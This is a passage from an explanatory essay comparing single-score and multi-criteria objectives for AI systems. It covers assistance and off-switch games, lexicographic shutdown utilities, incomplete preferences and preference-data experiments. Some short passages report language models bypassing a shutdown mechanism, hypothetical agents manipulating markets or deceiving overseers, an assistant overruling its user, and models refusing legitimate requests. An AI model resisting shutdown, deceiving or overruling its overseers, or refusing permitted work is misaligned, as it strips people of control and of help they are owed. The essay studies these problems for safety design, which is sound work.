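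Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley contest Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward is the general case. A single number is a list with one entry, so an agent built for lists can also handle one number, but an agent built for one number can't handle lists. They think this flexibility matters because public attitudes can shift quickly, as has happened with climate change and public health.

The point about lost information is hard to dispute, but it covers only the criteria that somebody chose to measure. If the developer starts to worry about honesty and nobody has scored it, both agents need new data. Multi-objective learning also generally needs more computation, especially with many objectives, and its software is less mature, according to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley. They estimated that it made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research. Whether its flexibility justifies these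 drawbacks depends on how often the priorities change.

### Animals and powerful machines

Vamplew and colleagues expect that if separate rewards are useful, evolution will have produced them. Animals seek food, water, company and sex, and avoid pain. These drives work on different timescales, since an animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. Even the need for salt involves separate signals from taste, digestion and the blood. Dopamine mainly reflects the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, although it may look like a single reward signal in the brain.

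Vamplew and colleagues admit that one region of the brain may represent something like a common currency for different goods, but they object that its exchange rates vary, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. That doesn't rule out a single score, because a designer can make the reward for food depend on how hungry the agent is. Evolution also partly supports Silver and colleagues, because selection for reproductive success alone produced hunger and animals' other drives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a machine would have to change its own structure to repeat this, so designers would do better to build in several rewards from the start. That may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't follow from the facts about animals.

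Silver and colleagues' pebble collector reminded Vamplew and colleagues of a well-known thought experiment about the danger of powerful systems, in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. In a more ordinary example, they warn that software that trades a household's solar power might learn to manipulate the market with false bids if its reward covers only comfort and cost. They recommend adding criteria for safety and ethics, or building agents that settle for a good enough result.

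An agent that maximises a weighted sum of pebbles and safety is still maximising one number. Including safety improves its behaviour, but a single score can include safety too. Separate criteria help beyond this when the rule for combining them doesn't let a gain on one make up for a loss on another, or when the agent can recognise an unfamiliar trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a person what to do, or shut down safely. They don't claim that this would be enough for a machine far more intelligent than its overseers, since it might deceive them or reason in ways they couldn't follow. Neither they nor Silver and colleagues tested such a system, so this part of the dispute rests on judgment.

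### People and hard cases

Some of these objections predate the exchange with Silver and colleagues. In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argued that one number cannot be the sole objective for sophisticated algorithms that affect people. A doctor, they point out, orders many tests and tries to bring the results into normal ranges, which differ between patients, rather than maximising a single health score. The doctor may tolerate a poor result on one test to correct a more dangerous one. Kloumann and Tygert accept that a single score may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. They also exclude scores invented after the event, such as 1 for whatever happened and 0 for everything else, because these cannot be used to make decisions.

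Kloumann and Tygert's most technical argument comes from statistics. Suppose someone has to estimate three unrelated quantities from noisy measurements, and the noise has the same known spread for each. Charles Stein and Willard James showed that adjusting each estimate based on the other two lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Kloumann and Tygert find it bizarre that mixing unrelated data should improve a single measure of success. The theorem is correct, and a person who cares only about the total error has good reason to make the adjustment. The adjustment becomes a problem when the three quantities belong to three different people, because a lower total doesn't guarantee a better estimate for each of them.

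Their alternative resembles a legal system, in which authorities set boundaries, forbid what crosses them, and respond quickly when something goes wrong. They think this is more robust when people disagree or cheat, unless too many people test the boundaries at once. They argue mainly from familiar examples and known results, and do not test an algorithm built this way.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* applies a similar criticism to current language models. In one example, a security expert asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. A model trained on one score may refuse a legitimate request or give dangerous help, and the score doesn't show whether the model noticed the conflict or asked if the user had authorisation. The paper calls this loss of information value flattening. It also objects to compensation, in which a high mark for helpfulness can hide a serious safety violation.

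To illustrate the problem, the researchers gave four models 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between groups, or missing information. Of the 364 responses, 13.7% handled the difficulty properly, and 27.2% did so at least partly. The prompts were synthetic, and the researchers describe the test as a demonstration, not a benchmark. The results suggest that these models often answer when they should first ask a question or point out a conflict. They can't show that scalar rewards cause this behavior, because the test didn't include similar models trained on separate criteria.

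The paper also concedes that separate criteria would not be enough. In its example, a hospital compliance officer urgently needs a board briefing about a spreadsheet that a contractor may have leaked. A system could score speed, usefulness, privacy and accuracy separately and find an undominated plan for extracting the data without ever establishing whether the officer has permission to see it.

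## Middle positions that use an uncertain score, thresholds or priorities

The assistant in the hospital example could have asked whether the officer had permission to see the spreadsheet. Designers can keep a single score and still give an assistant a reason to ask such questions by making the assistant uncertain about what the right score is. Other designers use minimum standards or strict priorities to limit how much a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another.

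### Averaging over unknown weights

Suppose the assistant answering the question about the drain doesn't know how much its user cares about usefulness compared with safety, and treats every weight *w* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Answer A scores 2 + 7*w*, so its average is 2 + 7 × 0.5 = 5.5. C scores 9 − 7*w*, which also averages 5.5. B still scores 5 and D 4, so these averages equal the scores at *w* = 0.5.

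The same holds for any other beliefs about *w*, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum at the average weight. An assistant whose beliefs average 0.7 should send A, just as if it knew *w* was 0.7. So uncertainty about ends does not by itself give an expected-utility maximiser a reason to keep criteria separate. A designer who wants B needs another argument, such as one for judging each answer by its lowest score across the possible weights. The calculation also assumes that a point is worth the same whichever weight is correct, which is debatable when the weights represent different moral views.

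If the assistant can learn the weight before it chooses, it will send A when *w* is above 0.5 and C when *w* is below 0.5. When *w* is above 0.5, its average is 0.75, so A scores 2 + 7 × 0.75 = 7.25 on average. C does equally well when *w* is below 0.5. Asking therefore raises the expected score from 5.5 to 7.25, so it is worth up to 1.75 points. If the user's time and annoyance would outweigh that gain, the assistant should guess.

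The assistant only needs to know whether usefulness or safety matters more to this user, not the exact weight. To act on the user's reply, it needs separate marks for usefulness and safety, as it does when a developer's priorities change.

### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one utility function, but only the person knows it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out three principles for these games. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

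In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this idea to a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it may act. They show that the robot has an incentive to let the human switch it off if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is somewhat rational. A robot that is certain what the human wants never gains by waiting.

The drain example shows why. Suppose the assistant can send A, send C, or let the user choose. A careful user always picks the answer that is better by their own weight, while a hasty user picks the worse one a fifth of the time.

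| What the assistant believes about *w* | Best score without deferring | Deferring to the careful user | Deferring to the hasty user |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.76 |
| It is between 0.4 and 1, all equally likely | 6.9 | 7.02 | 6.41 |
| It is between 0 and 1, all equally likely | 5.5 | 7.25 | 6.55 |

An assistant that is certain of the weight gains nothing by deferring to the careful user and loses 0.84 points by deferring to the hasty one. An assistant with no idea of the weight does better by deferring to either user. The assistant in the middle row is still uncertain, but it knows enough that the hasty user's mistakes would lose it more points than the user's information would gain.

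Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version. In their model, a person reports preferences between options, and the robot fits a Gaussian process to these preferences. This statistical model gives a range of plausible utility functions instead of a single estimate. The robot then carries out its own proposal, leaves things as they are, or defers to the person. A person of bounded rationality compares the options' true values plus random noise, so they often choose wrongly when the options are close in value and rarely when one is much better.

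If the person is fully rational and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal. The person will pick the better option in each case, and the average value of those picks can't be lower than the average value of always taking the same option. If the person makes mistakes, deferring is never optimal when the robot is certain, and when the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the numbers, as in the table.

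Benavoli and colleagues first proved these results in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which also covers payoffs with several criteria. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues had already allowed for a human who may not be rational. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational human in that paper always tries to get the worst result, which they consider unrealistic.

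They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot received 30 noisy preferences and then chose what to do. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty, with different degrees of approximation, led to broadly similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not estimate human utility with a model that gives only point predictions, such as a standard neural network. The simulations were a favourable test, though, because the true utilities came from the same family of functions that the robot assumed. If that assumption were wrong, the robot could be confident in a wrong estimate and fail to defer.

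Even a small penalty for communicating weakens the result. A robot that is certain will then never defer, even to a rational person, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it already has. An uncertain robot will defer only if the answer is worth the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to stay in charge not to penalise the machine for asking. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare also makes them look more error-prone to the machine, and so less worth consulting.

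Garber and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty: the user and the assistant may disagree about the facts. Suppose a user rejects the milder method for the drain because they believe it produces dangerous fumes, but the assistant believes it doesn't. Even if the assistant knows the user's weights perfectly, it may expect a better result from overruling the user. Benavoli and colleagues accept that such disagreements undermine their guarantees and leave the problem to future work.

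In all these models, the machine defers because deferring has a higher expected score. This incentive weakens as the machine learns more about the person or rates their judgment as less reliable. Designers who want a criterion to hold regardless have to limit how far gains on other criteria can offset a failure to meet it.

### Minimum standards and strict priorities

In the drain example, strict priority for safety selects C. If the assistant instead sends the most useful answer that scores at least 5 on safety, it sends B, which no weighted sum selects.

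The designer still has to choose the minimum threshold, which matters as much as choosing a weight. If the threshold is 2 or less, the assistant sends A. It sends B if the threshold is above 2 and no higher than 5, and C if it is above 5 and no higher than 9. If the threshold is above 9, no answer passes, and the designer needs another rule. A designer who is unsure of the right weight may well be just as unsure of the right threshold.

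Thresholds can also make a tiny difference in a mark have a large effect. B just meets the minimum of 5 for safety. If the grader had given it 4.9, the assistant would send C instead, and usefulness would fall from 5 to 2. Under equal weights, the same error would change B's total by only 0.05. A threshold is therefore a poor choice when many options lie close to it and the measurements are noisy. It also gives no credit for safety above the minimum, so the assistant would prefer an answer that scores 5.1 for usefulness and 5 for safety to one that scores 5 for usefulness and 9 for safety.

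Another choice is whether the minimum applies to every answer or only to the average. If only the average safety mark must reach 5, the assistant can send A four times out of seven and C the other three. Average safety is 5 and average usefulness is 6, which beats B, but more than half of users get A.

### Utilities in order of priority

Giving one objective strict priority over another violates the continuity axiom, so Hausner's theorem applies and each outcome may need a list of utilities instead of one number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on this theorem. The agent averages each entry over the possible outcomes, then compares the lists in order of priority, using later entries only to break ties.

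A designer can change the numbers in such a list in more ways than an ordinary utility without affecting any choice. Besides rescaling each entry, the designer can add any multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower-priority one, because the lower one counts only when the higher ones tie.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries are needed. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a case that needs exactly two. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. Among safe outcomes, all four axioms hold. The first entry is then the negative of the probability of disaster, and the second is the value of the safe outcomes.

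For the household robot, an undamaged home is scored (0, 1), a broken vase (0, 0) and an injured dog (−1, 0). Driving straight is certain to break the vase and gives (0, 0). Swerving has a 0.5% chance of hitting the dog and gives (−0.005, 0.995). The robot drives straight because that option has the higher first entry, although it would have swerved under the single utility that valued a broken vase at 0.8. If driving straight carried the same 0.5% risk to the dog, the first entries would tie and the robot would swerve because of the second.

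Shakerinava and colleagues then extend this to agents that earn rewards step by step. They assume that past events never change how the agent ranks possible futures, except for events after which nothing further matters. Suppose a step earns a reward *r*, the future after it is safe with probability *s*, and the second entry for that future is *v*. If the step doesn't end the process, the second entry for the whole course of events is

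*s* × *r* + γ × *v*,

where γ is a positive number that sets how much the future counts. With *r* = 10, *s* = 0.9, *v* = 4 and γ = 1, this gives 13 instead of the 14 that simple addition would give. The missing point reflects the 10% chance of disaster, since a course of events that ends in disaster keeps none of the reward earned along the way. The first entry is just the chance of disaster in the future, again with a minus sign.

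This kind of agent is easier to plan for than one with a limit on its average risk. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, there is a fixed policy that is best from every starting point and never randomises. An agent with a limit on averages may need to randomise, like the assistant that mixes A and C, and its best policy may depend on where it is likely to start. If a taxi company limits average risk across all its trips, how fast a taxi may drive on one road depends on how dangerous the other trips are. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the fact that limits on averages violate both the independence and continuity axioms, while strict priority violates only continuity.

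Their proof assumes that every criterion is discounted, so later results count for less. In the two-entry safety model, a disaster counts in full however late it happens, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that model. A fixed time limit avoids the problem if the agent can observe how many steps remain.

In another example, an agent has to reach a target, and the direct route crosses an unsafe area. If risk is only penalized, or a small amount is allowed, the agent cuts through the area to save distance. If safety has strict priority, or the risk limit is zero, it goes around. But if every route carried some risk, a limit of zero would rule out all of them, while strict priority would still select the safest.

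The main objection to strict priority is that the top criterion can leave the others with no influence. Benavoli and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gives "do not kill" strict priority might refuse to drive out for coffee. More generally, precise estimates of risk almost never tie. If one route has an estimated risk of 0.0100% and another 0.0101%, the agent takes the first even if it is ten times as long and the difference is measurement error. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

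Designers can soften the rule by ignoring small differences in safety, but this can make the assistant's preferences circular. Suppose it treats safety marks within one point of each other as tied and then compares usefulness, and it has three answers with safety marks of 7, 6 and 5 and usefulness marks of 1, 2 and 3. It prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because each is more useful and close enough in safety. But it prefers the first to the third, because the first is two points safer. Rounding safety marks into fixed bands removes the circle, but then a tiny difference in safety across the edge of a band outweighs any difference in usefulness.

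### Putting a shutdown instruction first

Strict priority is more plausible for a criterion that an agent can clearly satisfy or fail. Benavoli and colleagues propose using it for shutdown instructions. They describe a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to complete their tasks. An agent that only maximises a score for its tasks has a reason to do this, since it can't finish them once it is off.

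Benavoli and colleagues want an agent that never blocks a shutdown its user has asked for and never causes one the user hasn't asked for. They also want its preferences about shutdown to be independent of its preferences about tasks. They prove that a fixed value for being shut down can't meet all three requirements. If the value is high enough to stop the agent from blocking a shutdown, the agent will also cause shutdowns the user hasn't asked for. The score has to reward compliance with the current instruction instead.

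A large enough bonus for compliance works when the number of tasks is limited. If compliance is worth 50 points and an agent can gain up to 10 points per task by ignoring the instruction, it will comply when four tasks are left but may not when six are. Making the bonus infinite doesn't help, because every plan that complies then has an infinite score and the agent can't tell good work from bad. A list of two utilities solves both problems. The first entry is 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise, and the second is the value of the tasks, so no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction.

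Benavoli and colleagues would build the first entry into the agent, which would learn only the second from people's preferences. If the training data didn't record what the user had asked for, the agent might learn a general liking for being on or for being off. They leave how to implement such a system to future work.

They think shutdown avoids much of the trouble with "do not kill" because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. This is reasonable as long as the agent only chooses between complying and not complying, since many plans will tie on compliance and the agent can choose among them by how well they accomplish its tasks. But if the first entry measured the probability that a future shutdown would work, the crowding-out problem would return. The agent might neglect its tasks to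 check the switch repeatedly, because each check makes a failure very slightly less likely.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five separate utilities in order of importance: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. They are combined into a single score by a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights, although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic.

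A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority when differences on the higher criteria have a minimum size and the value of the lower ones is limited. The drain answers have whole-number marks from 0 to 10, so a weight of 11 on safety and 1 on usefulness is enough. C then scores 101, B 60, D 48 and A 31, which is the order of their safety marks. Nayebi similarly limits the task's value and sets the other weights high enough that no task can make up for a safety violation.

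He proves that in a single round the best policy always waits for human approval when it can, tells the truth and keeps the off switch working. Unlike in assistance games, the incentive to wait doesn't depend on what the human or the assistant knows, so disagreements about the facts can't remove it. The drawback is that the assistant asks for approval even when it is certain of the answer and the question wastes the user's time.

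Nayebi also bounds the chance of a violation when the learned utilities differ from the true ones. Suppose the task can add or subtract at most 1 point, and an irreversible effect subtracts at least half a point before weighting. Weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 then meet his conditions. If the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01, and the policy falls short of the best one by at most 0.01, the chance of a violation in one round is at most 16%. The bound depends on the largest error in any possible situation, which developers can't establish by testing a sample of situations.

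The guarantee for longer interactions is much weaker than it looks, because its proof works only if each round counts for less than a ninth of the previous one. The proof requires the safety margin for irreversible effects to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is how much each round counts compared with the one before. That margin is always smaller than the weight on irreversible effects, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. Widening the gaps between the weights doesn't help, because it also raises the sum. With γ that low, the bound on the chance of a violation grows more than ninefold with each added round and soon passes 100% unless the errors are tiny.

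## Must a rational agent rank every pair of options?

Strict priority breaks the continuity axiom, but it still ranks every pair of answers. Many advocates of separate criteria would also give up completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. If rationality requires it, a designer who can't rank two answers hasn't finished thinking, but otherwise a single score may impose rankings that nobody holds.

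### Equally good or not ranked

Suppose a designer can't choose between two answers about the blocked drain, C and A−. Answer C scores 2 for usefulness and 9 for safety. Answer A− is answer A with a helpful step left out, and it scores 8 for usefulness and 2 for safety. Putting the step back gives A, which scores 9 and 2. If the designer found A− and C equally good, then any improvement to A−, however small, would make it better than C, so A would be better than C. If the designer still can't choose between A and C, then A− and C were not equally good.

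A person torn between two careers often stays torn when the salary in one of them rises slightly. If the person had ranked the careers as equally good, the raise would have settled the matter. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer that works on a similar principle. People could commit to a slightly improved version of either a lottery or a sum of money, or they could keep the two original options open and choose a week later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer inferred that a person who turned down both improved versions had no ranking of the originals.

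The argument rules out equality, but it doesn't show what holds instead. Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems better, and a slightly more creative Mozart wouldn't clearly beat Michelangelo, so they aren't equal. But Mozart is plainly more creative than a very bad sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, from the bad one up to Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one small step could make a comparable pair incomparable. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and so must be on a par. Critics reply that many small steps can add up to a change that no single step makes, as when a man gradually goes bald.

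The ranking may also exist without the designer knowing it. Suppose the correct weight on usefulness is between 0.4 and 0.6. A beats C if the weight is above 0.5, and A− beats C if it is above about 0.54. A designer who knows only the range will hesitate over both pairs, even though one option in each pair is better. The small-improvement argument can't distinguish this designer from one who has no ranking to discover.

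The philosopher John Broome offers a third reading, that "better" is vague in such cases, just as "bald" is vague when applied to some people. Chang objects that people are happy to settle borderline cases of baldness by stipulating an answer, but doing the same for a hard choice between careers seems to ignore something still at stake. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called a gap in someone's preferences tentative if it comes from limited information and assertive if it comes from an unresolved conflict of values.

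If a person's ranking exists but is unknown, an AI system can ask questions or average over the possible weights, as in an assistance game. If there is no ranking, more information about the person won't reveal one, and averaging would treat the possible weights as guesses at correct weights that don't exist.

### What survives without completeness

Giving up completeness leaves most of utility theory intact. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms, there is still a single utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers. But the function also orders pairs that the agent doesn't rank, so someone who sees only the utilities can't tell which rankings are the agent's own.

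A set of utilities avoids this problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that if preferences between lotteries satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, there is a set *U* of utilities such that the agent likes lottery *p* at least as much as lottery *q* exactly when

E_p[*u*] ≥ E_q[*u*] for every *u* in *U*.

Here E_p[*u*] is the expected utility of the lottery *p* under the utility function *u*. The agent prefers *p* to *q* if *p* has at least as high an expected utility as *q* under every function in the set, and a higher one under at least one. If the two lotteries have the same expected utility under every function, the agent finds them equally good. If *p* has the higher expected utility under some functions and *q* under others, the agent doesn't rank them. When the set contains only one function, the result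 is von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Suppose the designer's set contains all weighted sums that give usefulness a weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Each option's sum changes linearly with the weight, so an option that scores higher than another at both 0.4 and 0.6 also scores higher at every weight in between.

| Option | Usefulness | Safety | Sum at *w* = 0.4 | Sum at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
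| A− | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The designer prefers A to A−, the coin flip to B, and every other option to D. The designer does not rank C against either A or A−, as in the small-improvement argument. If further thought narrowed the range to between 0.55 and 0.6, the designer would prefer A to every other option in the table.

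The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a common continuity condition, weaker than the theorem's, guarantees a set of utilities when the space of options has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many. The choice of continuity condition therefore doesn't matter for a designer comparing a handful of answers.

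The same mathematics also fits Broome's reading. Each utility in the set can represent one way of making "better" precise, and an option is definitely better when it is better on all of them. So the theorem doesn't settle whether the gaps in the ranking are real or only reflect vagueness in "better".

An agent with gaps in its ranking still has to choose. Sen's rule lets it choose any option as long as it prefers no available alternative to it. In the table, this allows A, C and the coin flip, and also B if the assistant can't randomise. Sen called such options maximal, as distinct from optimal options, which are at least as good as every alternative and may not exist when the ranking has gaps. Costa-Gomes and colleagues retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't decide between them and bought neither, although he would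 happily have bought either on its own. Sen's rule would have let him buy either encyclopedia but not leave without one.

Benavoli and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, under which an option must come first on at least one of the utilities. A and C pass, but B fails even when the assistant can't randomise. The stricter rule therefore has the same drawback as a weighted sum for a designer who regards B as a good compromise. When several options pass, neither rule chooses between them. Benavoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often choose in two stages, first discarding inferior options and then using a secondary criterion or chance to pick among the rest.

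### The money pump

The main argument for completeness is the money pump. Suppose the assistant has drafted answer A and accepts any replacement unless it prefers its current draft. Someone suggests C, and the assistant accepts because it doesn't rank C against A. The person then suggests A−, and the assistant accepts again because it doesn't rank A− against C. It now has a draft it likes less than A.

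If the trades continue and the person alternately takes a point off the usefulness of the A-type answer and the safety of the C-type answer, after eight swaps the assistant will have an answer that scores 5 for usefulness and 2 for safety. That answer is worse than D at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, even though each answer was unranked against the one before it.

An agent with circular preferences is in a worse position because it prefers each new option to the last, so it has a reason to make every trade, while the assistant here is only permitted to make them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts this difference in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) but still defends completeness. He thinks something is wrong with preferences that permit an agent to give up A and end with A− when it could foresee ending up worse off.

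Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The assistant may still swap A for C, but it must then refuse A−, which is worse than the A it turned down. This rule never makes the assistant act against its preferences, since it has no preference between C and A−.

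Gustafsson's answer relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the outcomes it can still reach. Suppose two assistants have the same preferences and both have C as their draft, but one gave up A to get C and the other never had A. Thornley's rule forbids the first assistant to accept A− but allows the second to. Neither can still get A, so Gustafsson would ask why A should affect what one of them may choose.

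I̶t matters because the first assistant is carrying out a plan.

Before the first swap, the agent could plan to keep A, to take C and keep it, or to take C and then A−. The last plan is worse than the first, so Sen's rule, applied to whole plans, excludes it. By refusing A− later, the agent is just sticking to one of the other two plans. This seems a good answer to Gustafsson, but the agent must either foresee the offers or remember what it has turned down, whereas an agent with a complete ranking needs no such memory. An assistant that starts each conversation with no memory of the last can do neither across conversations.

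Another counter-reply is that avoiding these losses restores a ranking in practice. An observer who sees the assistant choose C over A, and then C over A−, could conclude that it prefers C. Qiu and colleagues' theorem about random policies strengthens this reply. It shows that if the assistant can randomise and plans everything in advance, any undominated plan maximises some weighted sum, so the assistant will behave like an agent with a single score.

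But the assistant's preferences don't determine which weighted sum that will be. Two assistants with the same gaps could follow different plans without either making a mistake, and one would seem to care more about usefulness and the other more about safety. The match also holds only for the choices the plan covers, so an unexpected choice may reopen the gap.

The money pump therefore shows that an agent shouldn't always be willing to swap one unranked option for another. It shows that the agent must rank every pair only if rationality requires separability, and an agent that would lose by obeying separability has a good reason to reject it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. It suggests that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within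 a limited area but don't fit any single utility function.

Thornley proposes making AI systems safer by training agents to have preferences between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which they shut down at different times. He hopes such an agent would do its tasks well without using resources to delay or hasten its own shutdown. If rationality required completeness, we might expect a more capable agent to fill these gaps in its preferences, which would remove the safeguard. Because the money pump argument is weak, there is one less reason to expect this, but that doesn't show that training can produce such preferences or keep them stable.

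### Forced choices in preference data

Developers often collect preference data by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this can make a rational person look error-prone. In their model, the person has two utilities, such as usefulness and safety, but no fixed weight between them. When the person has to choose, they use a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next around an average *t*. If one answer leads the other by *d*₁ on the first utility and *d*₂ on the second, the probability that the person picks it is approximately

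Φ( (*t* × *d*₁ + (1 − *t*) × *d*₂) / (τ × |*d*₁ − *d*₂|) ),

where τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%.

Suppose *t* is 0.6 and τ is 0.1. Answer A leads C by 7 points on usefulness and trails it by 7 on safety, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both 1.4. The person picks A about 84% of the time and C the other 16%. B is better than D on both criteria, so there is no conflict and the person picks B every time.

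A learner that assumes a single utility will treat the 16% as mistakes. In an assistance game, a machine that is certain what a person wants never gains by deferring to someone who makes mistakes, so forced choices can remove its reason to defer to a person even when that person made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start, but the proof alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it depends on the weight varying between occasions. Someone who always used the same weight would give consistent answers, though the data would still not show that they had found the options incomparable.

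Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to have the machine learn several utilities. The person then approves the machine's proposal only if it dominates the status quo, and otherwise keeps the status quo. If the person is rational, none of the machine's other actions dominates deferring to them. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the single-utility case, where deferring was optimal for an uncertain machine, because acting without deferring may also be undominated. Benavoli and colleagues nevertheless regard the two guarantees as essentially the same.

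A "can't compare" label may also mean either that a person can't tell two very similar answers apart or that they see each as much better in a different way. Drago and colleagues separate these cases by offering four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They require a model to make "equivalent" the most likely label when the options have the same value on every criterion, and "incomparable" the most likely when each option is much better on different criteria. They note that it is common to discard pairs for which the person states no preference, which throws away evidence of where the criteria conflict.

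The extra label makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no model that meets their requirements gives a convex training problem, so standard methods may settle on a solution that isn't the best available. In the model they propose, the labels also can't fully identify the criteria. With two criteria, the labels leave unknown which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of utilities can fit the same labels. A developer who wants to know how an answer scores on safety should therefore ask about safety directly.

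### An experiment on putting off a choice

Drago and colleagues support their fourth label with a finding by Costa-Gomes and colleagues that people choose more consistently when they don't have to choose every time. The study included two laboratory experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and 2018. Participants saw 26 menus, each offering two to five headsets from the same set of five. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now".

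One participant in four made a final choice from a randomly selected menu and won that headset. Winners who had earlier put off choosing from that menu lost £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second, and winners who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6. Costa-Gomes and colleagues counted a participant as fully consistent if a single ranking of the headsets could explain every choice the participant actually made. They analysed 282 people, 128 of whom had to choose every time.

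| Participants | Fully consistent when forced to choose | Fully consistent when free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 55% | 69% |
| Second experiment | 60% | 74% |
| Both experiments | 57% | 71% |
| Most decisive third, both experiments | 70% | 72% |
| Least decisive third, both experiments | 47% | 78% |

The difference was statistically significant when Costa-Gomes and colleagues pooled the experiments (p = 0.018), but not in either experiment alone. People who skip some menus also have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the researchers simulated random choices from the menus where each person had made a choice, and subtracted the share of simulations that were consistent by chance. The corrected scores were 0.57 for the forced group and 0.61 for the unforced group, so most of the 14-point gap disappeared.

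The results by personality are more persuasive. Participants answered a questionnaire about how hard they find it to make decisions. Among the least decisive third, consistency was 47% when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer, while among the most decisive third it was almost the same either way. This pattern fits the idea that forced choices between unranked options cause the contradictions, although these percentages don't include the correction for skipped menus.

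Putting off a choice doesn't by itself prove that someone lacks a complete ranking, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge. Participants in the first experiment could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have paid for information. A third experiment, with pairs of money lotteries instead of headsets, showed no overall difference in consistency between people who had to choose and people who could defer.

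## Can different goods and different people's welfare be put on one scale?

The preferences discussed so far have mostly belonged to one designer or user, but an AI system usually affects many people who want different things. Welfare economists, who study how policies affect well-being, have long argued about such cases. Their strongest argument for a single score is a theorem by Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

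### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

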